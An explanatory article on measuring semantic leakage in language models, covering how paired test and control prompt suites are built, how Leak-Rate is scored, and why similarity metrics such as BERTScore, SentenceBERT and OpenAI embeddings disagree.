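# Measuring Unintended Associations in Language Model Generation with Diagnostic Prompt Suites

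## What counts as an unintended association in generated text?

Text generated by a language model shows an unintended association when a detail in the request influences it and nothing in the task justifies that influence. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. OpenAI's GPT-4o continued the words "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". The model probably chose this answer because American school buses are yellow, but a man's favourite colour is almost no evidence of his job. Gonen and colleagues named this effect "semantic leakage", meaning that the meaning of an irrelevant word in the request shows up in the output. Researchers study this and similar effects with prompt suites, which are fixed sets of requests that test for one kind of behaviour.

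### How a model picks its words

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt, and the text that comes back is the generation, or output. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a large language model as a neural network that takes a context as input and returns a probability for each possible next word. To write a sentence, the software picks one word, adds it to the context and runs the model again. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be pieces of words.)

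*Semantic leakage*, a blog post by a consultant named Wood, lists the five most likely next tokens from a version of GPT-3.5, with their probabilities. After "He likes yellow. He works as a", these were "graphic" (9.67%), "software" (4.43%), "freelance" (3.23%), "painter" (2.26%) and "designer" (2.21%). When Wood replaced yellow with green, "gard" came second at 7.24% and "landsc" fourth at 2.98%, presumably the beginnings of "gardener" and "landscaper". Neither token was in the top five for yellow, so each had a probability of at most 2.21% there. Wood never got the bus driver from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, but changing the colour still changed GPT-3.5's probabilities.

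Sampling means drawing the next word at random according to such probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the usual rule. If the model assigns each word *w* a score *s(w)*, then at temperature *T* the probability of that word is

$$p_T(w)=\frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At temperature *T* = 1, the model samples words with its own probabilities. On Wood's list for yellow, "graphic" is about 4.3 times as likely as "painter", and halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 18. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely word approaches 1. At ordinary temperatures, a single output is weak evidence because the same prompt can produce a graphic designer on one run and a painter on the next. Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt ten times where they could, at four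 temperatures.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes this as estimating which words tend to follow which contexts. If "yellow" and "school bus" often appear together, a model predicts better if it raises the probability of one after seeing the other. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found evidence of this inside two models for relations such as country and currency. The more often both terms occurred together in the training text, the more closely a simple linear rule captured their relation in the model's internal numbers (a correlation of 0.82). The correlations were weaker for counts of either term alone (0.66 and 0.59).

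A model with only this training is a base model. In *Generative LLMs*, O'Connor (2024) contrasts it with the instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to encourage useful responses. Most people who use a chatbot use an instruction-tuned model.

### How much influence is "undue"?

Gonen and colleagues define semantic leakage as an "undue influence" of the meaning of words in the prompt on the output. Influence is undue when the output's relation to those words is "stronger than would be expected in natural distributions". The baseline is ordinary text, so if people who write about a man who likes koalas mention eucalyptus at a certain rate, a model leaks only when it mentions eucalyptus more often than that.

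But the paper never measures that rate. It compares the same model's output with and without the koalas, and its human annotators judged the models' completions but didn't write any of their own. So whether an association counts as "undue" depends on the choice of prompts. The authors picked cases where they considered the connection irrelevant "beyond debate", though this is clearer in some cases than in others.

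One of the clearest examples of an unintended association is GPT-4o's completion of "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". Liking koalas doesn't lead people to eat what koalas eat, and no charitable assumption about the man makes the answer reasonable.

The prompt "He likes green. He works as a" produced "landscape architect", which Gonen and colleagues call a more subtle case. The colour word seems to influence the answer far more than personality does, because other colours also produce jobs associated with them. GPT-4o made the man who likes yellow a school bus driver, and Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, got "firefighter" from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for a man who likes red. The green example is harder to judge on its own, since someone fond of green may be fond of plants, and a person who had to guess a job from that one fact might well give the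 same answer.

Idioms raise a different problem, because their literal meaning can leak into the generated text even when the prompt uses only the figurative one. Gonen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt in which a woman about to speak "got cold feet" and a day later stayed at home because she got hurt in her... The model supplied "ankle". This looks like leakage from "feet", but people often hurt their ankles, so the model might have chosen that word anyway. The leakage is clearer in another of their examples, where a woman gave a project "the green light" and GPT-3.5 had the invitations go out in envelopes coloured "bright green to match the theme of the project".

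Of the four cases, the story about Coral is the hardest to call "undue". When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a short story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a coastal town called Seaview and gave her a basket for seashells and the company of crabs and dolphins. A human author of children's books might deliberately make the same choices. Gonen and colleagues remark that leaks often read like something out of a children's story, but that resemblance doesn't help identify a leak when the text is a children's story. If natural text is the standard, the relevant comparison is fiction in which names carry meaning, and nobody has counted how often a character named Coral lives by the sea in such fiction.

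### Is it a fault?

Gonen and colleagues concede that it is "a point of contention" whether leakage should surprise anyone, and that its effects need not be good or bad. One argument in its defence is that a language model is supposed to use its context. Smilga compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on prompts in which someone had painted a house black, green, brown or orange and a woman then "saw a...". The smallest model continued with a tree in the yard whatever the colour. A larger one produced a ghostly figure for the black house and a squirrel on the roof for the brown one. The small model leaks less here because it uses so little of the information about the house. Smilga concludes that leakage is "not inherently negative" and can make a text richer.

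A second defence is that the model may be inferring a person's other traits from the one it was told. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by stating what one person likes and then prompting the model about someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They wrote 246 prompts in three versions: one person named throughout, one person referred to by pronoun throughout, and two different people. In all nine models, completions about the second person still leaned toward the irrelevant concept more often than chance. In four of the nine, they leaned further than when both sentences were about the same person.

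Chen and colleagues take this to rule out the profile-building explanation. It does show that a profile of Michael is unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version of the defence. Adjacent sentences are usually related, so a reader who reads about Henry's koalas just before Michael's dinner may suspect a theme or a joke. The prompt is so short that it offers little other context.

In the newsletter essay *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Marcus treats the school bus example as a symptom of "statistics without comprehension". He argues that such models learn correlations between words, which need not match any correlation in the world. For example, GPT-4o gave a doctor "Stayin' Alive" as his favourite song, though doctors probably like the Bee Gees no more than anyone else does. Blevins, who co-wrote the leakage paper, makes a milder claim in an interview with Beeker, in *Why and how AI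 chatbots are leaking our own information*. She says that next-word prediction teaches much that is "very surface level", and that concepts get entangled. Training on text does seem to teach models word associations, but probably not only those. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on child-directed speech and tracked how they linked words to what was in the surroundings. Early on, how often the two occurred together explained much of the learning, but in two of the three model types, later gains went beyond what those counts explained.

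The practical arguments seem stronger. One is that unintended associations can make generated texts too similar. A single Coral by the sea is charming, but a writer who wants variety has a problem if every Coral ends up there. Gonen and colleagues list creative writing among the uses that leakage could harm. People's own associations are fairly varied. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared word associations from people and models and found that models differ considerably in how much of the human diversity they capture.

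An association can also crowd out a relevant part of the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" had outweighed "singer". They then trained models from scratch on artificial data in which one of two competing facts was up to a hundred times as common as the other, and the error rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio. This failure differs from leakage, as in the school bus example, where an irrelevant word gains influence. Gonen and colleagues suggest that the two may combine. *Stochastic Chameleons* offers some support for this. Its experiments on factual questions with irrelevant context found two competing circuits inside the models, one working from the question and one bringing in cues from the context.

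In a medical example from Wood, GPT-4o received a description of an emergency patient with a high temperature and a headache whose favourite colour was yellow. It sensibly ranked a viral infection first, but then added that the colour "could be a subtle hint towards jaundice", an association that narrative coherence cannot justify.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gives a good general requirement, that a model should ignore harmless noise but respond to edits that change the meaning. Sensitivity is therefore not a defect in itself. Whether a particular association is a defect depends on what the user asked for. For example, a tendency to bring up the sea can suit a bedtime story but spoil a factual answer.

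### Priming, stereotypes and secrets

Psychologists have long studied something similar in people. Mangat, Taikh and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming*, review the evidence that people process a word more easily after a related one, such as "dog" after "cat" rather than after "table". On one account, activation spreads automatically from a concept to its neighbours in memory. On another, readers form expectations about what is coming, which takes longer, perhaps 300 milliseconds. The effect is robust, and *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) found it in the response times of 25,163 participants across 19 languages. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, found a broadly comparable pattern in GPT-3, an older model, which related "lime" to "lemon"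 more strongly than "tourist" to "lemon".

However, semantic priming in these experiments affects how quickly people recognise a word, whereas leakage affects the content of generated text. A person may recognise "dog" a little sooner after reading "cat", for example, without concluding that cat lovers own dogs.

Recent reading also influences people's choice of words. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had 38 English speakers fill in the missing word in sentences that many words would fit, such as one about Zach, who was afraid of injury and backed out of the... Without preparation, they produced the target word ("fight") 11.2% of the time. After reading it once in a different sentence, they produced it 28.4% of the time. Repeating a word is simpler than going from yellow to a bus, but it matters for the definition because people write the natural text that serves as the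 yardstick, so that text already contains some carry-over from recent words. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) found that grammar carries over too, with models tending to reuse a sentence construction that has just appeared in their input.

Social stereotypes are more closely related to unintended associations. Given "She works at the hospital as a", a model that answers "nurse" is arguably letting the gender of "she" influence the job, and Gonen and colleagues suspect that much of the documented gender bias arises this way. Stereotypes differ in whom they are about and the harm they can do.

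Semantic leakage, as in the school bus example, differs from a leak of private data. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, explain that a privacy leak occurs when a model reproduces sensitive material it memorised in training, whereas in semantic leakage the source is the prompt. An experiment in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) falls between the two. The researchers put a secret word in the prompt, told the model not to reveal it and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but a second model, shown two stories, matched a given secret to the right one up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The theme could reveal the secret, as when a story whose secret was "violin" featured a slender stringed instrument.

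Mood can carry over as well as meaning. Köprü and colleagues study "expression leakage", in which the mood of an irrelevant sentence affects the output. For example, they use the prompt "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is" to test whether the first sentence makes the completion gloomier.

### Changing one detail at a time

To tell whether the idiom led the model to write about a hurt ankle, we also need to know what the model writes without the idiom. A diagnostic suite therefore includes a control prompt and a test prompt in every item. In the koala case, the control prompt is "His favorite food is", and the test prompt is "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". The irrelevant word or phrase being tested, here "koalas", is called the concept. The model, the settings and the rest of the wording stay the same, so if the answers differ consistently, the added sentence must be the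 cause.

Sampling alone makes outputs differ, so an association must show up consistently to count. Researchers therefore run each prompt repeatedly and use many pairs of test and control prompts (the suite of Gonen and colleagues has 109 test prompts). They then count how often the test output is closer in meaning to the concept than the control output is. If the concept had no effect, this should happen about half the time, with ties split evenly.

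A pair of prompts like this shows whether a detail influences the output, but some influence is appropriate. "He is a vegetarian. His favorite food is" would also shift the answers, as it should. The comparison can't distinguish that shift from one caused by a liking for koalas, so whoever writes the prompts has to choose details that have no bearing on the answer. Keeping the prompts short also helps, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, long, natural contexts contain so many signals that nobody could trace a shift in the output to one of them. The drawback is that people rarely ask a chatbot to complete short sentences like these.

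## How is a suite of paired prompts built?

Gonen and colleagues wrote their 109 test prompts by hand and matched each one with a control. The choice of concepts, sentences and controls determines what we can infer from a difference between the two answers.

### Choosing the concepts

The researchers looked for categories with clear associations, including colours, foods, animals, songs and occupations. Koalas make a good concept because they are famous for eating one thing, so if eucalyptus turns up in an answer, its source is obvious. Chairs would be a poor concept because a model could draw on its associations with them and nobody would notice. The association has to be common in writing, but it needn't be accurate. For example, one of Meta's Llama 2 models gave "cheese" as the favourite food of a man who likes mice, although mice eat cheese mostly in cartoons.

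Some concepts are names. A larger Llama 2 model placed the friend of a man called Cedar in a treehouse, and the friend of a man called Ocean in a houseboat. Other concepts are cultural. A Llama 3 model wrote that dinner after a polka concert was pierogies and sauerkraut, and that dinner after a flamenco concert was paella. The concert prompts are weaker evidence than the koala prompt, because someone might well go to a Spanish restaurant after a flamenco show.

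Some prompts use idioms. These are harder to write because the surrounding sentences have to fit the figurative meaning while allowing a continuation related to the literal one. One prompt describes a woman as cold as ice, then sends the narrator to the library and leaves the model to say what the narrator reads about. GPT-4 chose cryogenics. Idiom prompts are useful because the literal meaning plays no part in the story, so it's hard to argue that the model was only using relevant context.

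Strong associations make leaks easy to recognise, but a suite also needs weaker ones to show how the effect fades as associations get weaker. *IDEAFix* (2026) studied creative prompting with tasks such as training a caterpillar. It presented each task without an adjective and with adjectives at three levels: ones that people often use in that domain, ones they rarely use there, and ones that would be surprising. A leakage suite built this way could include concepts with strong, weak and negligible links to the expected answer.

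### Choosing what the model completes

The unfinished sentence matters as much as the concept. An irrelevant word can change the ending of "His favorite food is", which has hundreds of reasonable endings, much more easily than that of a sentence with one obvious ending. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Putting a related word before the sentence helped BERT find the right answer only when the sentence left many possibilities open. When the sentence pointed strongly to one answer, the related word made that answer less probable.

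Gonen and colleagues also wanted short answers, because two people can usually agree on whether "bamboo" is closer to "pandas" than "pizza" is, but might disagree when comparing paragraphs. Most of the prompts therefore stop just before a noun. For the GPT models, the researchers put the instruction "Complete the sentence:" before the prompt. They also cut every answer at its first full stop, partly because the Llama models tended to add unrelated sentences.

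The instruction works less well on some models. When Chen and colleagues tried it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, about a third of the responses were conversational replies instead of completions. One included the sentence "This is a trick question!" and an explanation that horses don't eat food the way humans do. Because such a reply mentions the concept, an automatic comparison would find the two similar even though nothing has leaked. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini a stricter instruction to supply only the missing words. They used it for both the test and control prompts, so it can't explain a difference between the two, but Gemini received slightly different prompts from the other models.

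Using short answers can also miss associations that appear later. The researchers discard everything after the first full stop, so a model that names an ordinary food and then mentions koalas two sentences later would pass.

### Prompts that seemed likely to leak

The suite's most important limitation is how Gonen and colleagues chose its prompts. They say the suite stayed small because it is difficult to write prompts "likely to leak in a way that we can detect", which means they included prompts because they expected them to work. They don't report how many ideas they dropped, or whether they tried candidates on a model before keeping them.

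This is a sensible way to show that leakage exists, because it tests prompts where leakage is likely. It also allows a fair comparison between models, as long as every model gets the same prompts and the authors didn't tune them to one model. But the results can't show how often leakage happens in ordinary use. Suppose only one in twenty pairings of a hobby and an unrelated question produced a noticeable leak. An author with good instincts could still fill a suite of 109 prompts almost entirely with pairings that leak, which would make the problem look nearly universal.

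### Why the control matters

Gonen and colleagues kept most of the controls as plain as possible because they reasoned that anything extra could influence the answer. For simple prompts, they just removed the sentence with the concept. For longer prompts, they had to keep more of the original text. In one, a woman goes on a field trip to the zoo, and her sister is then given a shirt with a print of... The control keeps the field trip and removes only the zoo. If the researchers had removed the whole first sentence, they couldn't have told whether an animal on the shirt came from the zoo or from the idea of an outing.

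The controls are as much a part of the suite as the test prompts. When Smilga reused the 109 prompts on Qwen models, she had to identify the concept and the control for each one by hand, so her controls for the more elaborate prompts may differ from the originals. This is one reason to be careful when comparing her scores with the original scores.

Removing a whole sentence changes several things at once. Compared with "His favorite food is", the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" is longer, has an extra sentence, and mentions both animals and the fact that the man likes something. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how such comparisons can mislead. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, which on its own would suggest sensitivity to gender. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed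 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The amount of text that changes also matters. Yang and colleagues reworded patient descriptions to different degrees and asked a Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. Changing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and changing 60% changed 14%. Running each prompt many times, as leakage studies do, doesn't remove this problem. In the same project, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect larger than the model's ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out when compared with rewordings of similar size.

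Leakage suites are less vulnerable to this criticism because they measure the direction of a change. Yang and colleagues counted any change of answer in these percentages, whereas Gonen and colleagues test whether the answer moved towards the concept. There is no obvious reason why an arbitrary extra sentence should move a man's favourite food towards eucalyptus. A weaker form of the criticism still applies, because mentioning a man's tastes might lead the model to name something more distinctive than pizza, and mentioning any animal might lead it to name something leafy. Either change could bring the answer closer to "koalas" even if koalas in particular had no effect.

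### The koala prompts in full

Different controls can separate these possibilities. Here is the koala prompt with four of them.

| Version | Prompt | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompt | He likes koalas. His favorite food is | |
| Bare control | His favorite food is | The model gives this answer anyway |
| Neutral filler | He is lucky. His favorite food is | Added length, or the presence of any extra sentence |
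| Category word | He likes animals. His favorite food is | The general topic of animals |
| Another concept | He likes mice. His favorite food is | The mention of any particular animal |

The bare control identifies answers that are common regardless of what comes before them, but it can't separate the effect of mentioning koalas from the effects of the rest of the added sentence.

"He is lucky" has the same number of words as "He likes koalas" and has nothing to do with food or animals. If the model still answers "pizza" after it, neither the extra length nor the presence of another sentence explains why the model answers "eucalyptus" after "He likes koalas". (The match is approximate, since models read tokens and "koalas" may be more than one.) *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same idea when it compared a reminder that warned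 models against seeing false patterns with an unrelated reminder of about the same length. Both reminders changed internal features of the model related to structure and instructions, but only the warning substantially increased those related to analysis and causal reasoning. Without the unrelated reminder, both changes could easily have been attributed to the warning's content.

The category word is a stricter control. A model given "He likes animals" might reasonably infer that the man is a vegetarian and answer "salad", which is arguably closer to koalas than pizza is. If "He likes koalas" produces "eucalyptus" and "He likes animals" produces "salad", only the difference between salad and eucalyptus is specific to koalas.

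Chen and colleagues describe a control of this kind in an appendix, with "animals" in place of "koalas", but the templates printed below the description and the main text both use "His favorite food is" alone. For their prompts about gender, they did use generic phrases, comparing "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with "Someone shopped at some store".

Comparing with another concept is the most demanding test, especially when both concepts have associations to check. If eucalyptus appears only after koalas and cheese only after mice, a general tendency to give quirky answers can't be the cause. Psychologists have long compared related and unrelated words in this way, and *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) adapted their word pairs to test a language model. Pandas would be a worse second concept than mice because they also eat leaves,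 and answers that mentioned leaves in both cases would hide part of the effect.

In their study of grammar, Pucci and colleagues used three of these types of control. They compared the effect of a preceding sentence like "The woman gave the man the book" with the effect of no preceding sentence, a neutral one such as "Roger is lucky", and one that used the competing construction ("gave the book to the man"). They describe the last as the hardest comparison. The models tended to reuse a construction in all three comparisons.

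### Is any filler neutral?

A filler sentence may have effects of its own. *AMEL* (2026) tested how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments of computer code. Even filler that contained no evaluations shifted the judgments, although neutral messages that did contain evaluations produced a larger shift, about 2.5 times as large for a Llama model and four times as large for another model. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with concepts that have no gender stereotype, such as a coffee shop. A sentence in which someone came across one of these concepts raised the odds of a female word coming next by roughly 12% to 26% compared with the generic control, depending on the model.

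Research on people faces the same difficulty. In Stroop experiments, a word's meaning can match or clash with the colour in which it appears, and researchers measure how much this speeds up or slows down a response compared with a neutral word. *Disentangling Genuine Semantic Stroop Effects in Reading from Contingency Effects* found a speed-up of 39 milliseconds for colour words when the neutral words began the same way, and 65 milliseconds when they didn't. For words only associated with a colour, whether there was a significant effect depended on the choice of baseline.

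Researchers can check a filler by measuring its effect on its own. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) did this for text added to multiple-choice questions in statistics. Each of 26 models answered every question 30 times with the added text and 30 times without it. The differences in the number of correct answers centred near zero, so the additions didn't systematically help or hurt. A similar check for the koala suite would test whether "He is lucky" moves answers towards koalas. Individual fillers can still have odd effects, so using several different ones would be safer.

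A bare control is probably enough for a leak as specific as "eucalyptus leaves". The extra controls would be worth the trouble when a model describes a man who likes green as a landscape architect, because the cause of that answer is much harder to identify.

### Filling slots in a template

Filling in templates is faster than writing every prompt by hand. To test colours, Smilga wrote 20 templates, such as "The flowerpot is ___. The flower is a", each designed so that any colour would fit in the gap. She chose 11 basic colour terms and two shades of each, such as golden yellow and lemon yellow for yellow. Putting all 33 terms into each template gave 660 prompts. Half of them require the model to supply another colour, such as that of a fence after a sentence about white clouds, and the rest require something other than a colour.

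An advantage of slot-filling over hand-writing is that different concepts appear in the same sentences, as red and blue do in Smilga's suite. In a hand-written suite, koalas may appear in one sentence and yellow in another, so if koalas leak more, the sentence may be the reason. Each of Smilga's prompts also has 32 versions that use other colour terms, which could serve as the strict controls described above. Smilga instead compared each answer with the answer to a bare control such as "The flower is a".

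Although the total is 660, the suite covers only 20 situations, and many of the colour terms overlap. For example, "emerald green" and "olive green" both contain "green". Some shade names also introduce a second concept. If a model mentions lemons after "lemon yellow", it may be responding to the word "lemon" rather than the colour.

When a template's author wrongly assumes that a detail is irrelevant, every prompt built from the template also repeats the mistake. One of Smilga's prompts describes a cake with tangerine orange icing and asks for the colour of the candles. Many people would match the candles to the icing, so it is hardly an error for a model to do the same, yet the template repeats this doubtful case 33 times. Another prompt begins "The house was painted green. She saw a" and received the completion "green house". Smilga points out that the model may be referring back to the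 house already mentioned, but the scoring method counts this as leakage. A second sentence that could not be completed with the house would have avoided the problem.

Names such as Ruby and Violet both fit into the template "___ is a student. Her favorite color is", but set expressions such as "a white lie" and "in the red" need different contexts, so Smilga wrote those prompts individually. She gives the total for names and expressions as 60, although the list in her appendix has only 45 entries. Either way, this group is far smaller than the two groups of 330, so its results are less certain and it has little influence on the average for the whole suite. That is unfortunate, because the colour is most clearly irrelevant in these prompts, as someone called Ruby doesn't have to like red.

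### Adding a mood

Köprü and colleagues worked the other way round, starting with 60 control prompts, such as "Her passion is". They wrote three opening sentences for each: one positive ("I received a heartfelt compliment from a stranger"), one neutral ("I walked down the hallway") and one negative (the sentence about lost keys). This gave 180 test prompts. The researchers then reviewed the mood of each opening and settled it by majority vote.

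The neutral openings are valuable because they provide the filler control that most of the koala prompts lack. The three kinds of opening are also close in length, averaging 9.4 tokens for both negative and positive openings and 8.5 for neutral ones. The wording is less careful in places, and one published control reads "The music sounded is", which no continuation can turn into good English. The comparison is still fair because the test prompts contain the same words, but a model's response to a broken sentence may be weak evidence of how it responds to a normal one.

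To get more prompts without writing them, Köprü and colleagues built them from web sentences. Their program uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to estimate how positive, neutral or negative each sentence is. For each mood, it keeps the sentences the classifier is most confident about and samples from them at random, favouring those with the highest confidence. It then sets aside some of the neutral sentences and cuts them short to make control prompts. It makes three test prompts from each control by putting a positive, a neutral or a negative sentence in front of it. This produced 200 more samples, with 600 test prompts in total.

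This removes the authors' taste from the choice of individual sentences, and random pairing makes an opening unlikely to have any real bearing on the sentence after it. But the program still favours strong cases, because it picks the sentences whose mood is easiest for the classifier to identify. It also produces some very disjointed text. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* warns that joining two unrelated sentences creates combinations that don't occur in natural writing and may affect a model unpredictably. The warning also applies to hand-written pairs, though a human author can at least make the two sentences sound like part of the same story.

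The automatic method also failed to keep the openings balanced in length. In the web-based set, neutral openings average 15.7 tokens, negative ones 12.7 and positive ones 9.8. The neutral openings are 60% longer than the positive ones, so a difference between their effects could come from length as easily as from mood. Matching the sentences by length before pairing them would have been a simple fix.

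Köprü and colleagues made little use of the neutral openings. Their main measure compares the mood of a model's answer after a positive or negative opening with the mood of its answer to the bare control. If adding any opening, even a neutral one, tends to make answers gloomier or more cheerful, their scores include that effect, even though both suites contain the prompts needed to estimate it.

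## How is an association in the output scored?

Each pair of prompts yields two outputs, perhaps "pizza" from the control prompt and "eucalyptus leaves" from the test prompt. To score the pair, Gonen and colleagues ask only which output is closer in meaning to the concept, "koalas". The score is

$$L=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept},\text{test})>\mathrm{sim}(\text{concept},\text{control})\\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept},\text{test})<\mathrm{sim}(\text{concept},\text{control})\\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal}\end{cases}$$

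where "sim" is any measure of similarity in meaning. A person can judge it, or a program can compute it. The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores over all pairs, as a percentage.

### Five pairs by hand

This table uses invented outputs and invented similarities.

| Concept | Control output | Test output | Control similarity | Test similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| koalas | pizza | eucalyptus leaves | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
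| yellow | teacher | school bus driver | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 |
| doctor | "Imagine" | "Yesterday" | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1 |
| red | nurse | lawyer | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| mice | pizza | pizza | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The scores add up to 3.5, so the Leak-Rate is 3.5/5, or 70%. That doesn't mean that 70% of the outputs leaked. Similarity rose in three pairs, fell in one and stayed the same in one. If it rises in a share *r* of the pairs and falls in a share *f*, then

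$$\text{Leak-Rate}=50\%+\frac{r-f}{2}$$

Here *r* is 60% and *f* is 20%, which again gives 70%. A Leak-Rate of 70% therefore means that rises outnumber falls by 40 percentage points.

Leak-Rate ignores the size of the difference. "Yesterday" has little to do with doctors, but its rise of 0.01 counts as much as the rise of 0.40 for eucalyptus. If the model had answered "salad" for the man who likes koalas, with a similarity of 0.21, the Leak-Rate would still be 70%, although the average rise in similarity would drop from 0.104 to 0.026. A model that names eucalyptus in one pair out of five and repeats its control answer in the other four scores 60%, while a model whose answers all rise in similarity by 0.01 scores 100%. A high Leak-Rate is evidence of a consistent direction, but the leaks may be obvious or barely noticeable.

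The score counts only the direction, not the size, because similarity values depend on the program that computes them and a few extreme pairs could dominate an average.

### Is 50% really zero?

Gonen and colleagues treat 50% as the score of a model with no leakage. This baseline is fair only if adding an arbitrary sentence raises the output's similarity to the concept as often as it lowers it. Suppose putting "He is lucky" before the question about food moved the answer closer to "koalas" in 60% of pairs and further away in 40%. The baseline would then be 60%, and a model with a Leak-Rate of 70% would be 10 points above it instead of 20.

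All 13 models in Gonen and colleagues' study scored above 50%, with *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. These values rule out chance in the sampling, but they don't show whether 50% was the right baseline. Scoring several neutral fillers against the same concepts would show what score to expect when there is no association.

### Turning meaning into numbers

To compare meanings, a program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It can then compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b**, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

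$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists, treated as arrows, means that only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

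Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this invented example, "koalas" is (3, 1), "eucalyptus" is (2, 1) and "pizza" is (1, 3). For koalas and eucalyptus, the numerator is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 and the denominator is √10 × √5, or about 7.07, so the similarity is 0.99. For koalas and pizza, it is 6/10, or 0.60. Eucalyptus is closer to koalas than pizza is, so the pair scores 1.

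Gonen and colleagues computed similarity in three ways. BERTScore gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding tokens, matches each token in one text with its closest counterpart in the other, and averages the similarities. SentenceBERT produces a single embedding for a whole text, and its developers trained it so that the cosine similarity between two embeddings would reflect how similar the texts are in meaning. The third method applies cosine similarity to embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose training OpenAI has not documented.

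### The three methods disagree

GPT-4 had a Leak-Rate of 61.2% with SentenceBERT, 70.8% with BERTScore and 84.4% with OpenAI's embeddings. By the formula above, rises outnumbered falls by about 22 percentage points with SentenceBERT and 69 with OpenAI's embeddings. GPT-4 ranked last among the 13 models with SentenceBERT and third with OpenAI's embeddings.

All three GPT models scored between 84.4% and 85.5% with OpenAI's embeddings, and no Llama model exceeded 81.5%. BERTScore showed no such gap between the two families. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's embeddings capture subtler associations, which the GPT models produce more often. Another is that an embedding model and a chatbot from the same company have learned similar associations, which would make the chatbot's associations easier for the embedding model to detect. The researchers wanted scoring methods that were independent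 of the models under test for this reason, but OpenAI's embeddings were not independent of the GPT models.

Smilga had the same problem with the original 109 prompts and four sizes of Qwen2.5. By BERTScore, the model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had the highest Leak-Rate, at 83.0%. By SentenceBERT, it had the lowest, at 73.9%, and the 7-billion model had the highest, at 80.6%. Sampling can't explain this reversal, because both methods scored the same outputs. On the colour prompts that ask for something other than a colour, the 7-billion model's Leak-Rate was 88.5% by BERTScore and 70.3% by SentenceBERT.

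Even the name "SentenceBERT" refers to more than one model. Smilga used a different version from Gonen and colleagues, who caution that Leak-Rates are comparable only when the embedding method and prompts are the same. This casts doubt on her comparison of Qwen's 80.6% with the 71.7% she gives as the earlier study's highest SentenceBERT score. Chen and colleagues average the BERTScore and SentenceBERT results, which makes the score less dependent on the quirks of either method but hides any difference between the two results.

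The language of the output can also affect the score. When Gonen and colleagues tested GPT-4o in Chinese, SentenceBERT gave a Leak-Rate of 48.9%, which would mean no leakage. Human annotators found a Leak-Rate above 70%. The researchers believe this SentenceBERT model was trained mainly on English, so the low score is probably because it works poorly on Chinese.

Köprü and colleagues object to the whole approach because a single word and a sentence may not have comparable embeddings. This is less of a problem when both outputs are short noun phrases, since any penalty for comparing a word with a phrase applies to both and cancels out. But if one output is "pizza" and the other is a long clause about chocolate, the Leak-Rate may partly reflect the difference in length.

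### When the output repeats the prompt

Smilga traced most of the 3-billion model's high score to repetition. For example, when a cake had tangerine orange icing, the model described the candles as "tangerine orange" too. An output that contains the concept will usually be very close to it, so the pair scores 1 even if the model only copied a phrase. On prompts that give one colour and ask for another, this model scored 84.4% by BERTScore, while the other three scored at most 70.4%. All four ran with the same settings, and Smilga couldn't explain why only this one repeated itself so much.

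BERTScore may be especially prone to the problem because a copied word gets a near-perfect match whatever else the output contains, whereas SentenceBERT combines the whole output into one embedding. This difference would be consistent with the reversal on the original prompts, but it can't fully explain the results, since both methods rank the 3-billion-parameter model first on the colour prompts.

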